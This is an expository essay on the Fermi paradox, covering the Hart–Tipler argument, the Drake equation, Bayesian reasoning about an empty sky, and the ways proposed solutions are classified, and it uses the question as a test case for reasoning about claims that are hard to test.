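# The Fermi Paradox as a Test Case for Reasoning About Claims That Are Hard to Test

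## What the Fermi paradox claims

The Fermi paradox is the clash between the expectation that other technological civilizations exist and the fact that nobody has found one. The expectation comes from the size and age of the Milky Way, which holds roughly 100 billion stars and is about 10 billion years old. *Imagining the Alien* (2026) reports that astronomers have confirmed over 5,000 planets around other stars, and gives an estimated total of a few hundred billion for the Galaxy. With so many places and so much time, it seems odd that only Earth has produced radio telescopes and rockets. Yet there is no accepted evidence of extraterrestrial technology on Earth or in the sky, an absence called the Fermi observation. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) notes that no search has made a definite detection.

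The Fermi paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked a question on the subject over lunch but never published anything about it.

### The lunch at Los Alamos

Fermi died in 1954, and almost everything known about the lunch comes from letters that the three other physicists there, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, wrote thirty years later. Jones collected and printed the letters in *Where Is Everybody?* (1985). The four men ate at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. On the way to lunch they talked about flying saucers, and Konopinski remembered a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men were to blame for the city's missing trash cans. Jones found the cartoon in the issue of 20 May 1950, so the lunch most likely took place that summer, although York had guessed 1951 and Teller some time before 1950.

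The conversation had moved on when Fermi asked his question. Konopinski recalled it as "But where is everybody?", Teller as "Where is everybody?" and York as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" Everyone understood that he meant extraterrestrials, and Konopinski and Teller remembered laughter.

The letters differ on what came next. Teller thought that little did, except perhaps a remark that the nearest living beings might be very far away. York remembered Fermi calculating the probability of Earth-like planets, of life given such a planet, of humans given life, and the likely duration of high technology. According to York, Fermi concluded that we "ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". York also remembered Fermi suggesting that visitors might not have come because interstellar flight is impossible or never worth the effort, or because civilizations don't last long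 enough to manage it. He told Jones that he was much hazier about these last remarks and that Jones should probably discount them.

### From a question to an argument

No one turned Fermi's question into an argument in print for twenty-five years. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, names David Viewing as the first to make the paradox explicit, in 1975. (A technosignature is any observable sign of technology, such as a radio signal, waste heat or an artefact.) Viewing wrote that by all our logic we are not unique, "And yet we do not see them." He gave two possible explanations, that intelligent life is much rarer than most people believed or that someone is keeping our region of space in a natural state.

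In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astronomer Michael Hart (1975) started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. Hart argued that if such beings existed elsewhere in the Galaxy, they would eventually have developed space travel and colonized it, as humans have colonized the Earth. In his words, "they are not here; therefore they do not exist." He sorted the rival explanations of Fact A into four classes and rejected them all.

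Hart's argument rests mainly on the Galaxy being much older than the time needed to colonize it. He imagined a species sending expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, at a tenth of the speed of light. Each colony then sends out expeditions of its own. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would advance at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. Hart rounded up to 2 million years and used that as his unit. The Galaxy is about 5,000 such units old. For another species to have set out but not yet arrived, the first spacefaring species would have to have appeared after some 5,000 units, and humans less than one unit later. Hart thought this was possible but would be a remarkable coincidence.

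In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler proposed that a civilization could explore the Galaxy with machines instead of colonists. In his paper, which the Catalan magazine *Ciència* translated as *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), a civilization launches a probe that builds copies of itself from asteroids and other debris at its destination and sends the copies on to further stars. The civilization pays only for the first few probes. Tipler estimated that three slow ones would cost about 3 billion dollars, a tenth of the price of the Apollo programme. With the rockets of 1980, a probe could leave the Solar System at about 0.0003 of the speed of light, and exploring the Galaxy, which is roughly 100,000 light-years across, would take some 300 million years. A faster probe, travelling at a twentieth of the speed of light, would take 100 years to reach the next star, 5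 light-years away, and another 100 to copy itself. At that rate, exploring the Galaxy would take 4 million years.

Milan Ćirković's review *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) gives the time to cross the Galaxy as 1 million to 100 million years. Much of that spread reflects how long settlers wait before moving on. *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* (2013) models ships that always fly at 15 per cent of the speed of light and take 206 years over an average hop. The frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light if each colony prepares for 103 years before launching its own ships, and at a thousandth if it prepares for 31,000. Even the slower frontier would cross the Galaxy in about 100 million years, a little over 2 per cent of the Earth's age of 4.46 billion years.

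Some estimates are far longer. Newman and Sagan calculated in 1981 that a species with low population growth might need the age of the Galaxy or longer to spread across it. Probes that do not reproduce are also slow. *A Computational Analysis of Galactic Exploration with Space Probes* (2009) cites a simulation in which eight probes, each carrying smaller ones, took 292 million years to explore 4 per cent of the Galaxy. The short timescale therefore depends on colonies or probes that keep reproducing. Where they do, it is well supported. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues modelled a settlement front among moving stars, only some of which have planets worth settling, and found that the Galaxy fills readily under conservative assumptions about ship speeds and launch rates.

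Put together, the argument has seven premises.

1. The Galaxy contains a very large number of planets, some of them suitable for life. (Observed for planets in general; partly inferred for suitable ones.)
2. Most Earth-like planets are older than the Earth. (Inferred from observation: Ćirković cites a calculated median age of 6.4 billion years, about 1.9 billion more than the Earth's.)
3. On some of the older planets life began and led to a technological civilization. (Assumed.)
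4. At least one of those civilizations, or its machines, spread from star to star and kept spreading. (Assumed.)
5. Such a spread takes between 1 million and 100 million years to cross the Galaxy. (Calculated, from assumed speeds and pauses.)
6. It would have reached the Solar System and left something here that we would have noticed by now. (Assumed.)
7. We have noticed nothing. (Observed, though people have examined very little of the Solar System closely.)

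The first six premises together imply that we should see evidence of visitors, and the seventh is that we don't, so at least one of the seven is false. Hart rejected the third, but others could consistently reject a different one. The argument is hard to dismiss mainly because the fourth premise requires only one expanding civilization at any time in several billion years.

### Whether it is Fermi's, and whether it is a paradox

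Robert Gray, who spent years searching for radio signals from other stars, objected to both words in the name. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) traces the phrase to a 1977 paper by David Stephenson, who used it while discussing Hart's conclusion. In Gray's reading of the letters, Fermi doubted that interstellar travel was feasible but never that extraterrestrials existed. Gray preferred the name "Hart–Tipler argument" and thought the Fermi label had done harm by lending a famous physicist's authority to the case against SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he ended funding for NASA's SETI programme in 1981.

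The letters support Gray only in part. No one at the table reported that Fermi denied the existence of extraterrestrials, and that conclusion does belong to Hart. But the evidence that Fermi doubted interstellar travel consists largely of the remarks that York asked Jones to discount. York expressed no such reservation about Fermi's calculations, which implied that visitors should have come many times over. That result already conflicted with the apparent absence of visitors, and this conflict is what "Fermi paradox" now refers to.

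Gray's second complaint is that Hart's argument is not a paradox in the usual sense, meaning a statement that contradicts itself or seemingly sound reasoning that ends in a contradiction. He points out that Hart assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that they would colonize the Earth, and that they would stay for many millions of years. Any of these assumptions may be false. He adds that two hundred years ago, people could have said that dinosaurs are not here. *There Is No Fermi Paradox* (1985) had made a related point, calling it a fallacy to infer that extraterrestrials cannot exist from the lack of observations.

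Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied that the history of a name has no bearing on the problem it labels. Astronomers study planetary nebulae, for example, even though they have nothing to do with planets. He also denied that a paradox in physics has to be a contradiction in logic, and gave Olbers' paradox as an example. In an infinite, unchanging universe full of stars, every line of sight would end on a star and the night sky would be bright. The night sky is dark, so one of the assumptions was wrong, and it was worth finding out which.

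If Hart meant his conclusion as a proof, Gray's objection succeeds, because three of the seven premises are assumptions. But the objection does not remove the mismatch. Someone who resolves the mismatch by giving up the fourth premise, and accepting that interstellar travel may be impossible, takes on a claim about engineering that may also be false.

### The Drake equation

The calculations that York remembered resemble a formula that the radio astronomer Frank Drake drew up in 1961. The Drake equation estimates N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that are detectable at a given time, as a product of seven factors:

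N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| R | Stars that form in the Galaxy each year | Measured |
| fp | Fraction of stars that have planets | Measured |
| ne | Planets per such star with an environment suitable for life | Partly measured |
| fl | Fraction of suitable planets on which life begins | Unknown |
| fi | Fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | Unknown |
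| fc | Fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology | Unknown |
| L | Years for which a civilization stays detectable | Unknown |

The product of the first six factors is the number of new civilizations per year. Multiplying that by how long each one lasts gives the number that exist at once, just as a hospital that admits ten patients a day and keeps each for three days has about thirty patients at a time.

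*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) points out that only three of the seven factors can be observed. The formula can therefore return almost any number. Suppose that one suitable planet forms each year and that civilizations last 10,000 years. If each of the three unknown fractions is one in ten, N is 10. If each is one in ten thousand, N is one hundred-millionth, and a civilization like ours would almost certainly be alone in the Galaxy. No measurement so far rules out either case.

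### Bayes' rule and an empty sky

Since nobody can look up the answer, the dispute comes down to how far the Fermi observation should change a person's mind. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic. It starts from a prior, the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before taking a piece of evidence into account. It then needs two likelihoods: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and its probability if the hypothesis is false. The result is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

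posterior = (prior of H × likelihood of E if H is true) ÷ (total probability of E),

where the total is the top line plus the same product for the case in which H is false.

Let H be the claim that a civilization is transmitting within range of a radio survey, with a prior of 0.5. The survey was brief and covered few frequencies, so it had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a transmission, and it detected nothing. The probability of that result is 0.8 if H is true and 1 if H is false, ignoring false alarms. The posterior is therefore 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 0.44, down from 0.5. If the survey had had a 99 per cent chance of detecting a transmission, the same result would have lowered the probability to about 0.01.

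The prior matters too. Someone who began 99 per cent sure that other civilisations exist, and whose survey had a 90 per cent chance of detecting them if they did, would still be about 91 per cent sure after hearing nothing.

In these terms, Hart held that if other civilizations had arisen, the likelihood of an Earth without colonists would be close to zero, so Fact A should all but rule out those civilizations. Gray's list of unproved assumptions gives reasons to think that likelihood is a good deal higher.

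### Three separate questions

Whether other civilizations exist is a separate question from whether they should have come here or whether we should have detected them from a distance, and the same assumptions can lead to different answers. Crawford works through an optimistic case in which one new civilization arises in the Galaxy every year. If each lasts 1,000 years, about 1,000 exist today, one for every 100 million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away and might well be beyond the reach of present searches, so we should expect radio silence. But at that rate about 10 billion civilizations would have arisen over the Galaxy's history, roughly one for every ten stars, and any of them could have sent something to the Solar System, which would make the lack of visitors very hard to explain.

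Ćirković treats the absence of visits and the absence of signals as one problem, the Great Silence, because both visits and signals would be detectable traces of intelligence. That classification is reasonable, but it is a poor guide for anyone applying Bayes' rule, because the lack of artefacts on Earth and the lack of radio signals have different likelihoods under the same hypothesis, as Crawford's numbers show.

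Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that even if many civilizations travel between the stars, they may not reach every system. When settlements had finite lifetimes in their model, the founding of new colonies eventually balanced the loss of old ones. Clusters of settled systems formed, surrounded by large regions that stayed empty for long periods. The Earth could lie in such a region, or it could have had settlers so long ago that geological processes have erased their traces.

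Timing as well as distance limits which signals we can detect. Spahn and Teufl count about 65 years in which humans have been able to pick up interstellar radio signals. A signal from a planet 300 light-years away can have reached us in that period only if it left between 365 and 300 years ago, so we could not have heard a civilization that fell silent earlier or began transmitting later. Spahn and Teufl simulated planets that pass at random from no life to primitive life, intelligence and a space age, and calculated how often at least one signal would have arrived. Over a wide range of settings, assuming habitable planets are common, the median probability was below 0.42. It fell below 0.06 when planets typically took as long as the Earth did, about 4.5 billion years, to produce a space age. These figures depend on the ranges that Spahn and Teufl chose for quantities nobody has measured.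 The simulation also assumes that planets develop independently and that none is settled from another, so a low chance of hearing a signal does not answer Hart's question about visitors.

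## Why the question is used to test reasoning

Some writers care less about whether aliens exist than about how people reason when they cannot find out. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued that the empty sky looks puzzling mainly because people put point estimates into the Drake equation, which are single numbers that don't show how uncertain each quantity is. In a later FAQ with the same title, Sandberg agreed that this was armchair astrobiology and wrote that "All of this is epistemology and statistics rather than astrobiology or SETI proper". He considered SETI a great example because people keep learning more about some of the factors.

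Milan Ćirković had already used the puzzle to bring hidden assumptions into the open. In his 2009 review, Ćirković set out to analyse the "often tacit methodological assumptions" behind the proposed answers. He argued that the size and age of the Galaxy and the lack of detections produce a paradox only together with five further assumptions:

- Naive realism: the world is much as we perceive it, so we really have found no traces of extraterrestrials.
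- Naturalism: life and intelligence arise by natural processes.
- Copernicanism: nothing is special about the Earth, or about humans as observers.
- Gradualism: the processes at work today also explain the past.
- Non-exclusivity: we should prefer explanations that need few independent causes over those that need every civilization to behave alike.

Under this scheme, anyone who wants to escape the paradox has to say which assumption to give up. Ćirković later sorted the answers this way in his book *The Great Silence*. The astronomer Jason Wright (2018), reviewing the book in *Milan M. Ćirković*, called most of the discussion philosophical "in the best sense of the term". He also found that Ćirković had asserted two premises without justification, and he doubted both. The first is that some ancient technological species would by now dominate the energy budget of the Milky Way. The second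 is that we could hardly have failed to notice such a species.

The philosopher Alexandre Costa-Leite holds that the paradox is "not ontological, but epistemic", meaning that it concerns what humans can detect, not what exists. In *Formalizing the Fermi paradox and combining consistent explanatory hypotheses* (2022), he writes it as three sentences that cannot all be true: if extraterrestrial intelligences exist, they are detectable; they exist; they are not detectable. He counts a proposal as a solution only if it removes one of these sentences. He calls the zoo hypothesis, on which advanced civilizations deliberately leave us alone, an explanation but not a solution. That seems wrong, because a civilization that hides successfully would be a counterexample to the first sentence.

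Others have used the question to try out or teach a technique. The statistician Radford Neal devised a rule for reasoning from one's own existence. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), he tried the rule on four puzzles and then used it to estimate the density of intelligent observers in the Galaxy. The modelling-software company Lumina rebuilt Sandberg and colleagues' model as a "powerful illustration" of how stating uncertainty can change a conclusion. LoPresto (2023) described a survey for astronomy courses that asks students to choose one of three kinds of solution and give their reasons. Most chose the answer that other civilizations exist but are not here.

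In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox and what reflection it provides*, the author drew a lesson about research communities, asking why it had taken so long for anyone to do the statistics properly and whether people are biased towards grand, intriguing solutions. A commenter doubted that anyone had made the mistake, at least since Hart's 1975 paper, and said that researchers used single numbers for convenience and varied them to see how much the result changed. In an FAQ, Sandberg answers a similar complaint by citing papers that give very confident minimum values for the probability of life. But researchers who use a point estimate do not necessarily draw the wrong conclusion from it, so it is much less certain that a whole community failed than that the arithmetic is correct.

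### What makes the question useful

The Fermi observation is a single negative result, and nobody can rerun the history of the Galaxy to see whether the result repeats. In *The Rest is Silence*, Nielsen (2025) built a thought experiment on this, imagining a universe with no life beyond Earth, not even microbes. Everything we have observed so far fits that universe and one full of undiscovered civilizations equally well. Philosophers call two such theories empirically equivalent. The equivalence here is temporary, because better telescopes and spacecraft could find things that one theory predicts and the other excludes.

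We also know of only one inhabited planet. The website Centauri Dreams, discussing Jon Willis's book *The Pale Blue Data Point*, compares this to drawing a line through a single point, which anyone can do in infinitely many ways. A technological species took about 4 billion years to appear on Earth. That might be typical, or the typical time might be a hundred times longer. The single example also influences what people look for. In *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology* (2026), the philosopher Kristina Šekrst notes that astrobiologists search for carbon-based chemistry that uses water because that is the only kind of life they know. She is writing about the whole field, which she calls a "science of absence", and not about the Fermi question in particular.

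The expected number of civilizations is a product of factors, several of them unknown. Capeia's *Above and Beyond in Search for an Improved SETI Theory* (2019) compares the Drake equation to another problem associated with Fermi, estimating the number of piano tuners in Chicago. That estimate can be built from guesses about the number of households, the share that own pianos and the number of pianos one tuner can service. Each guess may be wrong by a factor of two or three, but the errors partly cancel, and the answer can be checked against a business directory. The errors in the Drake equation can be vastly larger, and there is no count of civilizations to check the result against.

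Explanations of the silence are easy to invent. In Spahn and Teufl's simulations, very different histories of the Galaxy led to the same silence. They collected the settings under which we should expect no contact, looked for groups among them, and found a continuum with no pronounced clusters. These settings tended to have short-lived civilizations, but most of the other quantities could lie almost anywhere in their ranges.

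Sandberg and colleagues complain that people consider many of the proposed mechanisms only because they would explain the silence, without independent evidence for them. The mechanisms also have to be extremely reliable. If 99 per cent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1 per cent could still fill the sky with signs of their presence. Ćirković's non-exclusivity gives a way to compare such proposals. An explanation based on universal nuclear war requires the same accident to happen independently on every planet. A gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from a cosmic explosion, could cause extinctions across a large part of the Galaxy at once, so one event could explain the silence of many planets.

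No single science covers all the factors. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) contrasts the astrophysical terms with the biological, historical and sociological ones, whose values depend more on accidents of development and may not hold everywhere. An astronomer can measure how often stars form but has no special knowledge of how long societies last or whether they expand. An essay in The New Atlantis raises the question of whether intelligent life tends to colonize new habitats or whether only some human societies have had that tendency. A reader replied that a tiny proportion of expansive civilizations would be enough to create the puzzle. The essay's question is one for historians and anthropologists, but the reply depends on how many civilizations there are, which again involves astronomy and biology.

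Each new piece of evidence about the Fermi paradox bears on only part of the problem. Ćirković's review lists nine developments that he thought had made the paradox more serious, including the discovery of planets around other stars, microbes that survive extreme conditions, and signs that life began early on Earth. Another was that astronomers had found no civilization using the energy of a whole galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues agree that nearly all stars probably have planets, but they think the probability that life begins remains almost unconstrained. On their view, counting planets can determine one factor without making the product of all the factors much more certain.

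Nielsen describes how exploring our own Solar System might change what we believe about the Fermi question. If explorers found no life beyond the Earth, a sterile universe would become more credible. If they found life on another world that shared our ancestry, they would learn that life can travel between planets, but separate origins would look somewhat less probable. If they found life with a separate origin, that would be evidence that life starts easily.

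### A pathogen escaping from a laboratory

In his FAQ, Sandberg suggests applying the same approach to other chains of uncertain steps, such as those leading to a pathogen's escape from a biosafety laboratory. He says that accounting honestly for the uncertainty can leave a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes keep a substantial probability even when the most likely risk seems acceptable. He thinks this is one reason risk estimates tend to be overconfident.

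He gives no figures, but invented ones show the effect. Suppose an outbreak occurs only if, in the same year, a worker becomes infected, nobody notices, and the worker infects people outside. If the best guess for each step is 1 in 100, the risk is 1 in a million per year. Now suppose each probability could equally well be 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The chance that all three are 1 in 10 is 1 in 27, and in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000 per year. The average risk over all 27 combinations is about 1 in 20,000 per year, about fifty times the best guess.

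This calculation treats the three uncertainties as independent. If poor training raised all three probabilities together and good training lowered them together, the chance of the worst combination would be 1 in 3 and the average risk about 1 in 3,000. Sandberg and colleagues also treat the factors of the Drake equation as independent in their main model. Sandberg acknowledges in his FAQ that strong correlations can produce unexpected results, but says they don't seem likely to overturn the paper's conclusions.

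The average is more useful to a regulator of laboratories than to someone asking whether the Milky Way is empty. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* gives the example of God flipping a coin and creating 10 billion alien civilizations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is 5 billion, but an empty sky would be no paradox, because it would just mean the coin had landed tails. There is only one Milky Way, and the average describes neither of its possible states. A regulator responsible for thousands of laboratories needs the average to know how many outbreaks to expect each year, and can use reports of accidents and near misses to correct the estimates.

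### The case that too little is known

The physicist Chad Orzel thinks the whole debate is "data-poor and bullshit-rich". In *Fermi Fallacies* (2014), he objects both to physicists who calculate that aliens should be everywhere and to biologists who calculate that they should not. He argues that we know too little about any of the parameters to have a meaningful discussion.

Orzel supports this by questioning the usual argument. He asks what a species would gain from the enormous expense of sending self-replicating probes to other stars. Such probes could mine icy bodies in the outer Solar System without our noticing, and we might also miss an alien counterpart of *Voyager* flying past. Travellers able to live in space for centuries would have little need of the Earth, because they could settle in the asteroid belt, where raw materials are easier to reach. Visitors would have a reason to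 land only if they could survive the journey in hibernation and rebuild a biosphere on a planet, but could not build habitats in space. Orzel also considers it ludicrous to think that radio searches have ruled anything out, because they have been so brief and the spectrum is so large.

In a Caltech lecture quoted on the blog Isegoria, the novelist Michael Crichton said that the Drake equation can give any value from "billions and billions" to zero, and that "An expression that can mean anything means nothing." He concluded that SETI was a religion, not a science. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Drake equation, the Fermi paradox, and the sociology of science fiction* endorses the view that no probabilistic analysis can give guesswork scientific weight. Wright, who works on SETI himself, takes a milder position. Davis (2021) quotes him as fearing that theoretical work on the paradox has reached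 "strongly diminishing returns" that will last until someone detects something. He advises theorists to "stay close to the data".

Following the philosopher John Pollock, Šekrst separates rebutting defeaters, which are direct evidence against a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. When astronomers reported phosphine, a possible sign of life, in the clouds of Venus in 2020, critics replied that the signal might come from sulphur dioxide. This undercut the evidence without showing that Venus was lifeless. Orzel's remarks about probes also undercut the evidence, because if we would probably not notice a probe, our failure to notice one is little help in judging whether any came.

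That is a good argument, but it is also reasoning about the Fermi question. It implies that the Fermi observation is likely even if visitors have come. Orzel also compares probabilities when he calls the absence of aliens "at least as likely" as any other explanation. His doubts are a strong reason not to draw confident conclusions from the silence, but they do not show that nobody can say anything useful about it.

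### What a stated range can rule out

The historian of astronomy Steven Dick complained that estimates from the Drake equation differed by a factor of 100 million and that scientists seemed to bring their own prejudices to it. Sandberg replies in an FAQ that the range should be even wider, given how little anyone knows. He prefers the astronomer Jill Tarter's description of the equation as a way "to organize our ignorance". On this view, people should state the full range of values they consider possible and then accept what follows from it.

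Suppose someone is confident that the factors of the Drake equation, apart from the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, multiply to 1,000. N is then 1,000 times that fraction. The person claims to know only that the fraction lies between one in a billion and one. Under a log-uniform distribution, which gives every order of magnitude in a range the same probability, N exceeds 1 in three of the nine orders of magnitude, so the chance that it exceeds 1 is one in three. If the range starts at one in ten thousand, the chance is three in four. To be 99 per cent sure, the person would have to know that life begins on at least one in about 1,100 suitable planets.

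Nobody can consistently claim to have no idea how often life begins and also be almost certain that the Galaxy contains other civilizations. This limits what a person can believe, but the Galaxy may still contain many civilizations.

The same example also shows a weakness in the reply. If the range goes down to one in 10<sup>100</sup>, the chance that N exceeds 1 drops to 3 per cent, so someone could become nearly certain that we are alone just by claiming to know less. Critics can fairly say that the reply still relies on guesswork, because someone has to guess the ends of the range instead of the number.

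Lumina's modellers tested how much this matters. They thought Sandberg and colleagues had used an implausibly wide range for abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter. They rebuilt two versions of the original model and obtained probabilities of 48 and 84 per cent that no other detectable civilization exists in the Galaxy. Under less extreme assumptions, the probability was 17 per cent when life began on 16 per cent of suitable planets, and 23 per cent when that share was given a spread of values averaging about 9 per cent. The chance of being alone was substantial in all four versions but above a half in only one. All four kept the original ranges for the other six factors, so they do not test those ranges.

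The choice of distribution matters as well as the choice of range. *Do SETI optimists have a fine tuning problem* considers the ratio between the rate at which civilizations arise and the rate at which they die out. If that ratio has a log-uniform distribution, the fraction of suitable worlds with a civilization is most likely to be close to zero or one. A half-full Galaxy would require the two rates to be roughly equal, which is true for few of the possible ratios. But someone who expressed ignorance by treating every fraction as equally probable would have no reason to reject a half-full Galaxy. The conclusion therefore depends partly on which quantity a person claims to be ignorant about.

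Stating a range for each of the seven factors is better than stating a single number, but it does not answer the part of the objection that concerns steps missing from the model. Davis quotes Rasmussen as saying that the Drake equation "cannot account for things which we have not even thought to consider". An overlooked obstacle to intelligence would make N smaller, while an overlooked way for life to spread between stars could make it larger.

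### Questions with higher stakes or more data

In *Aliens Cause Global Warming* (2003), Crichton extended his complaint to other subjects, arguing that belief in extraterrestrials had paved the way, step by step, for belief in global warming. Crooked Timber's *Science and pseudoscience* reconstructs the argument as running from the Drake equation through predictions of nuclear winter (the cooling that might follow a nuclear war) to global warming, and calls it specious. The comparison fails because climate researchers, unlike those studying the Fermi question, have long records of measured temperatures, understand much of the physics independently, and can compare a model's forecasts with what happens. An uncertain factor in a climate model may still need a range of values, but the data can narrow it.

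Higher stakes also make it harder to suspend judgement. A person can leave the question of extraterrestrials open for decades with little consequence, but a regulator has to decide whether to license a laboratory. Waiting for better evidence is also a decision, because the laboratory either operates or stays closed in the meantime. Stating the uncertainty helps the regulator see that the risk may be much larger than a best guess of one in a million. The regulator must still decide what risk to accept, which also depends on the harm an outbreak would do and the value of the research.

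When there are many similar cases, people can check a method before relying on it. The forum discussion *An empirical test of anthropic principle* discusses testing anthropic reasoning on the settlement of islands. Anthropic reasoning draws conclusions from the fact that we exist to make observations. One participant objected that people already know a good deal about volcanic eruptions and how quickly settlers spread. Another answered that the aim was to test the method, not to learn about the cosmos from islands. Existing knowledge helps with this because it provides known answers, which the Fermi question lacks. But a rule that worked for islands might fail for galaxies, where the timescales are far longer and we have only our own history to go on.

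## Listing the possible answers and what each must explain

The 2015 edition of Stephen Webb's popular book on the Fermi paradox describes seventy-five solutions. *Fermi paradox solutions map*, a chart on a discussion forum, is also meant to list every possible solution, but not to estimate how likely each one is. We can't apply Bayes' rule directly to lists like these. The entries overlap, since life could be rare and civilizations could also destroy themselves, so giving every entry its own probability would count some possibilities twice. Many entries are also too vague to imply any particular probability that we would see no sign of other civilizations. To compare hypotheses, we need to know which step of the argument each one denies, how many separate things must turn out the same way for that step to fail everywhere, and what we should then expect to observe.

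Hart's four classes were an early attempt to sort the answers by the step they deny. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright and colleagues, 2014) summarizes them: interstellar travel is infeasible, extraterrestrials don't care to come, they have not had time, or they came and we didn't notice. According to *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox*, people who believe in extraterrestrials usually deny that others have mastered interstellar travel and begun to colonize, or that colonization is fast, and some even deny that our own civilization is typical.

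### Ćirković's families

Ćirković sorts the answers by the general assumption each one gives up. Of his five assumptions, he keeps naturalism throughout and uses non-exclusivity mainly to compare answers. Giving up each of the other three produces a separate family of answers. His 2009 review left a few proposals about how civilizations spread outside these families, and his 2018 book puts such proposals in a fourth family, which he calls "logistic".

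| Family | Ćirković's name | What it gives up | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are here, or hiding | Solipsist | Naive realism | Zoo hypothesis, simulated universe |
| Life or intelligence is rare | Rare Earth | Copernicanism | Few planets suit complex life |
| Catastrophes reset or end civilizations | Neocatastrophic | Gradualism | Gamma-ray bursts, nuclear war, deadly probes |
| Expansion is slow, limited or unattractive | Logistic | Assumptions about the economics of expansion | Unsustainable growth, migration to the Galaxy's rim |

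Ćirković treats each assumption as something we might have to give up to accept an answer. In 2009 he judged gradualism the easiest to give up, because geologists and biologists had already accepted that sudden events, such as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, shaped Earth's history. He called the solipsist answers "a council of despair".

Identifying the assumption each answer rejects is useful because it makes people say what they are giving up, but it doesn't show how probable the answer is. For example, accepting that impacts mattered on Earth does little to show that catastrophes have silenced a whole galaxy. The boundaries between the families of answers are also unclear. Explaining the silence by universal nuclear war requires rejecting non-exclusivity as well as gradualism. Ćirković's catastrophe family also includes the idea that civilizations transform themselves into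 something unrecognizable, partly because the change would be sudden.

### The reliability test

Hart used an imaginary species on a planet of the star Vega to show why explanations based on alien behaviour are weak. A lack of interest in space travel might explain why the species stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but its descendants a thousand years later might feel differently, and the explanation would not cover the inhabitants of Procyon, Sirius and Altair. Wright and colleagues use the term "monocultural fallacy" for taking a motive that might suit one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species for all time.

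Self-destruction would have to be very reliable to explain an empty sky. Suppose that 10,000 civilizations would otherwise be visible from the Earth, and that each independently has a 99 per cent chance of destroying itself first. About 100 would be expected to survive, and the chance that none would is less than one in 10<sup>43</sup>. At 99.99 per cent, the expected number of survivors is one, and the chance of an empty sky is only 37 per cent. For that chance to reach 95 per cent, each civilization's chance of escaping could be no more than about one in 195,000. Sandberg and colleagues object that such answers require strong claims about how all alien societies behave, although we cannot claim similar knowledge of our own.

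How reliably civilizations must destroy themselves to explain an empty sky depends on how many would otherwise be visible. If there would be only three, a 99 per cent self-destruction rate leaves the sky empty 97 per cent of the time. But as Wright and colleagues point out, someone who defends the self-destruction answer by assuming so few civilizations has mostly adopted the answer that intelligent life is rare.

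A shared cause could explain an empty sky no matter how many civilizations would otherwise have arisen. If a single event had a 30 per cent chance of sterilizing the whole region in which the 10,000 civilizations would have arisen, the chance of an empty sky would be at least 30 per cent, and the same would be true for 10 million civilizations. This is why Ćirković prefers gamma-ray bursts to nuclear wars as an explanation.

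One burst would not sterilize the whole Galaxy, however. Duncan Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, notes that a burst can sterilize planets no more than a few thousand parsecs (roughly 10,000 light-years) away, and that its effect even at that range is disputed. The habitable part of the Galaxy in his model is about 65,000 light-years across. If emptying it took twenty bursts, each with an even chance of happening in the relevant period, the chance of all twenty happening would be about one in a million. So a burst would be a much better explanation of why our own region is quiet than of why nobody has arrived from further away.

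### Here, or hiding

Anyone who believes that UFOs are alien craft has no paradox to solve. Other answers in this family explain why we see no sign of aliens. The novelist Stephen Baxter's planetarium hypothesis is that an advanced civilization has created an illusion of an empty universe around us. The best-known answer is the zoo hypothesis. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) traces the idea to Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) and the name to a 1973 paper by John Ball. Ball proposed that extraterrestrials "have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo".

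Critics object that the zoo hypothesis requires every civilization to obey the same rule against contact. A single message or spacecraft would break it, and the more civilizations there are, the more likely one is to do so. One defence is that the first civilization set the rule for everyone else. In 2011 Thomas Hair argued that the gap between the first and second civilizations could be very long, which would let the first influence all that followed. Forgan replied in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (2011) that the influence would have to pass from one civilization to the next without a break, and that the first civilization, or another early one, would have to last an extremely long time.

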